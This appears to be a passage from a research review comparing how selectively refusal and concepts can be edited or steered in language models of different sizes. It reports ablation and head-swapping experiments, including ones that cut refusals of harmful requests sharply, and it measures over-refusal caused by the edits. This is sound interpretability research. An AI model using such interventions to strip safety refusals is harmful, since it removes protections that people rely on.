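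The unedited models' refusal rates are the same in both versions of the paper, so the changes probably come from the edits rather than the test. In the first version, Kasliwal and colleagues selected the highest-scoring channels within each layer. In the current version, they rank channels across all layers, which concentrates the edit in a few layers in Llama 8B.

The settings also differ between models. In the current version, the learning rate is three times as high for the 1B and 3B Llama models as for the 8B model, and the health mask is 15% of channels in the smaller two and 20% in the largest. In Gemma-3, the larger model has the higher learning rate. Each combination of model and category also has its own strength. A difference in results between two sizes may therefore come from the tuning rather than from size, although such tuning is reasonable if the aim is to get the best edit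 for each model.

Selectivity can also mean refusing one category while still answering others, and the largest Llama model did worst by that standard. The table shows how the crime edit changed refusal of other unsafe requests on SORRY-Bench.

| Requests refused, before → after the crime edit | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 30% → 60% | 30% → 60% | 50% → 90% |
| Legal advice and tax evasion | 5% → 15% | 70% → 80% | 65% → 100% |
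| Sexual and related categories | 50% → 65% | 45% → 67.5% | 67.5% → 97.5% |

The health figures come from only 10 prompts, but the overall pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if the larger model had more distinct parts for each kind of refusal. Instruction following shows a similar pattern, with the edits lowering the 1B model's IFEval score by at most 3.2 points and the 8B model's by up to 8.5.

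### Single heads in larger models

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how single components affect political censorship and the refusal of harmful requests. He used 120 prompt pairs, each matching a sensitive prompt with a harmless one. For each attention head, he weakened the part of its output that distinguished the two prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to give the harmless prompt's reply to the sensitive prompt.

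He compared a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 generations. In all four pairs, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. If functional structure means that a few components produce most of the effect, then smaller models have more of it by this measure.

Frank also swapped each candidate head's activation between the two prompts, which he calls interchange. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average cost per token of the harmless reply on the sensitive prompt (its negative log-probability), $\ell(c)$ the cost on the harmless prompt, and $\ell(s; h \leftarrow c)$ the cost on the sensitive prompt when head $h$ has its activation from the harmless one. The head's necessity is

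$$\frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s; h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)} .$$

If the reply has a loss of 3 on the sensitive prompt and 1 on the harmless one, and swapping a head lowers the loss on the sensitive prompt to 2.9, the swap closes 0.1 of the gap of 2, so the head's necessity is 5%. This test still found heads with a positive effect in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Larger models may spread the same computation over more heads, which would explain both findings. If fifty heads share it instead of five, each contributes less, but swapping any of them still moves the output in the expected direction. Stronger self-repair in larger models would look similar. Frank's method could also explain the results. He measured the first effect in absolute units, so it could shrink because the larger model started with a smaller gap between the two prompts. He also tested a fixed set of candidates,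 which is more likely to miss the strongest head in a model with more heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152, of which he tested ten by interchange. In Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to different heads, with necessities of 1.3% and 2.0%.

The refusal experiments also show why single-head effects are a poor guide to editing. In Phi-4-mini, people judged 33 replies to harmful requests under each condition:

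| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The strongest single head | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the same layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Refusal is thus already spread over several layers in a model of about 4 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest head had a necessity of 8.45%, the highest of the three models that Frank analysed in depth. Yet altering a whole group of heads in that model reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 replies to 29. A strong effect on the probability of a reply does not guarantee that researchers can change the reply. Frank also didn't measure how these interventions affected unrelated tasks, so we can learn little from his results about selectivity in models of any size.

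### Steering from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined the problems of measuring steering across model sizes, using 17 models from five developers with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They steered the models with directions for individual concepts. For example, they measured how far a direction for Paris raised the log-probability of words for Paris above that of words for another city.

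With a common procedure, steering seemed to become steadily more effective as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This procedure added the same multiple of each model's own steering vector, always at the same relative depth. But the length of that vector varied between 12% and 27% of the length of the residual stream, with no clear relation to size. One model therefore received a push more than twice as large as another at the same nominal strength. Wu and colleagues instead fixed the size of the push relative to the residual stream:

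$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} .$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $d$ is the steering vector and $c$ is the strength. At $c = 0.2$, the added vector is a fifth as long as the residual stream vector, regardless of the steering vector's original length.

They also stopped using one layer for every model and instead chose each model's layer and strength on some of their 24 concepts, then tested those settings on the rest. A concept passed if its direction favoured it over the control concept, the control's direction favoured the control, and random directions favoured neither.

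| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and strength fixed in advance | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The first row could be mistaken for a collapse of steering in larger models, whereas the original procedure produced a rise. The second row has no obvious trend. The two rows come from different selection procedures, so their individual cells are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows how easily the choice of layer can create a pattern.

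Wu and colleagues call the original rise an artifact. It is not good evidence of a trend, but their corrected results do not rule one out. In those results, the steering effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters is about 4.5 doublings, so the total change could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of 3.3. A rise of 3.3 would be large, since most of the models with 24 billion parameters or more had an effect between 4.5 and 7.1. When Wu and colleagues used their stricter measure but kept the original units and layer, the slope was +0.22, slightly below the corrected slope, so the corrections mainly made the trend uncertain rather than removing it.

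Wu and colleagues cite a contrary result from a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that steering with the average difference between activations became less effective in larger models. They warn that procedures without a common unit can make effectiveness appear to fall with model size as easily as rise. The combined evidence does not establish that steering gets stronger or weaker with size.

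It also concerns the strength of steering more than its selectivity. Checking that a Paris direction favours Paris over Tokyo shows that the direction is specific to the concept, but not that steering with it leaves the model's arithmetic or refusals unchanged. Cities and animals are easy to tell apart, and concrete concepts responded more strongly than abstract ones, so the results may not extend to the fine safety distinctions in the claim about small models.

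### Functional localizers

Neuroscientists often find specialized brain regions with a functional localizer, which compares brain activity during two kinds of task. The same method could test directly for functional structure in language models. Researchers would find the units that respond more to one kind of input, remove them, and check whether only the ability tied to that input gets worse.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test for languages on all 17 models. They ranked MLP neurons by their importance to each language, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. They conclude that models of all these sizes have language-specific neurons. But removing one language's neurons harmed the other language more than the reverse, and the direction of this asymmetry flipped when they ranked neurons by the difference in average activation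 instead of by a gradient-based score. The finding that some specialization exists is therefore more reliable than any account of how it is organised.

How researchers remove the units matters too, because setting neurons to zero can make an arbitrary group look like a functional network. Suppose one neuron's activation is usually near 5 and another's is near 0.1, and neither is special to the task. A localizer that looks for high activation picks the first. Zeroing that neuron changes the layer's output much more than zeroing the second, so performance may fall for that reason alone. Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones doesn't solve this, since most random neurons are already closer to zero. A fairer test would match the typical activation of the two groups or use mean ablation. If typical activations also change with model size, zero ablation could produce an apparent trend in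 functional structure where none exists.

Wu and colleagues found the clearest differences in internal organisation between model families. All 17 models had neurons that tracked the size of numbers. Among the 30 best of these neurons, those that responded most to intermediate numbers were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. They were rare or absent in Qwen, where nearly all the best neurons responded more and more, or less and less, as the number grew. This difference persisted in models of around 70 billion parameters, so for numbers at least, a model's family is a better guide to its functional structure than its size is.

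### Separating size from everything else

Differences between model families complicate every comparison in this area. In the Frank study, the strongest head had a necessity of 1.0% in Mistral-7B and 4.7% in GLM-Z1-9B, although the models are similar in size. Even models that share a name can differ in more than size. The 8B Llama belongs to an earlier release than the 1B and 3B models, and Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs. Post-training, which teaches a model what to refuse, may also differ between sizes. Finally, no single mask size is neutral, because a mask that covers the same percentage of channels in two models covers more channels in the larger one.

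An experiment could control most of this:

1. Train models of at least four sizes on the same text, as with the Pythia family, and give them all identical post-training on what to refuse.
2. Before editing, measure with probes how well each model separates harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, using new prompts.
3. Tune the edit for every model with the same number of trials. Repeat with a fixed number of components and with a fixed share of them.
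4. Run each edit at many strengths and with several random seeds, and compare over-refusal where the models refuse equal shares of harmful requests.
5. Ablate the highest-ranked components in growing groups, together with random groups matched by layer, and measure the damage to refusal and to other tasks.

If smaller models over-refused more in step 4 but also separated the requests less well in step 2, weak representation could explain the result without any difference in functional structure. If they separated the requests equally well but were still harder to edit, and their refusal components did more for other tasks in step 5, the results would support the claim. If the models differed only in how many components it took to disable refusal, size would affect how widely refusal is distributed but not how selectively researchers can edit it.

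Even a clear result might not carry over to the largest closed models. The largest model that Kasliwal and colleagues edited has 12 billion parameters, and the other two studies used models with up to 72 billion. Closed models may also differ in architecture and post-training, and outside researchers cannot run these interventions on them because the interventions require access to the weights or activations.
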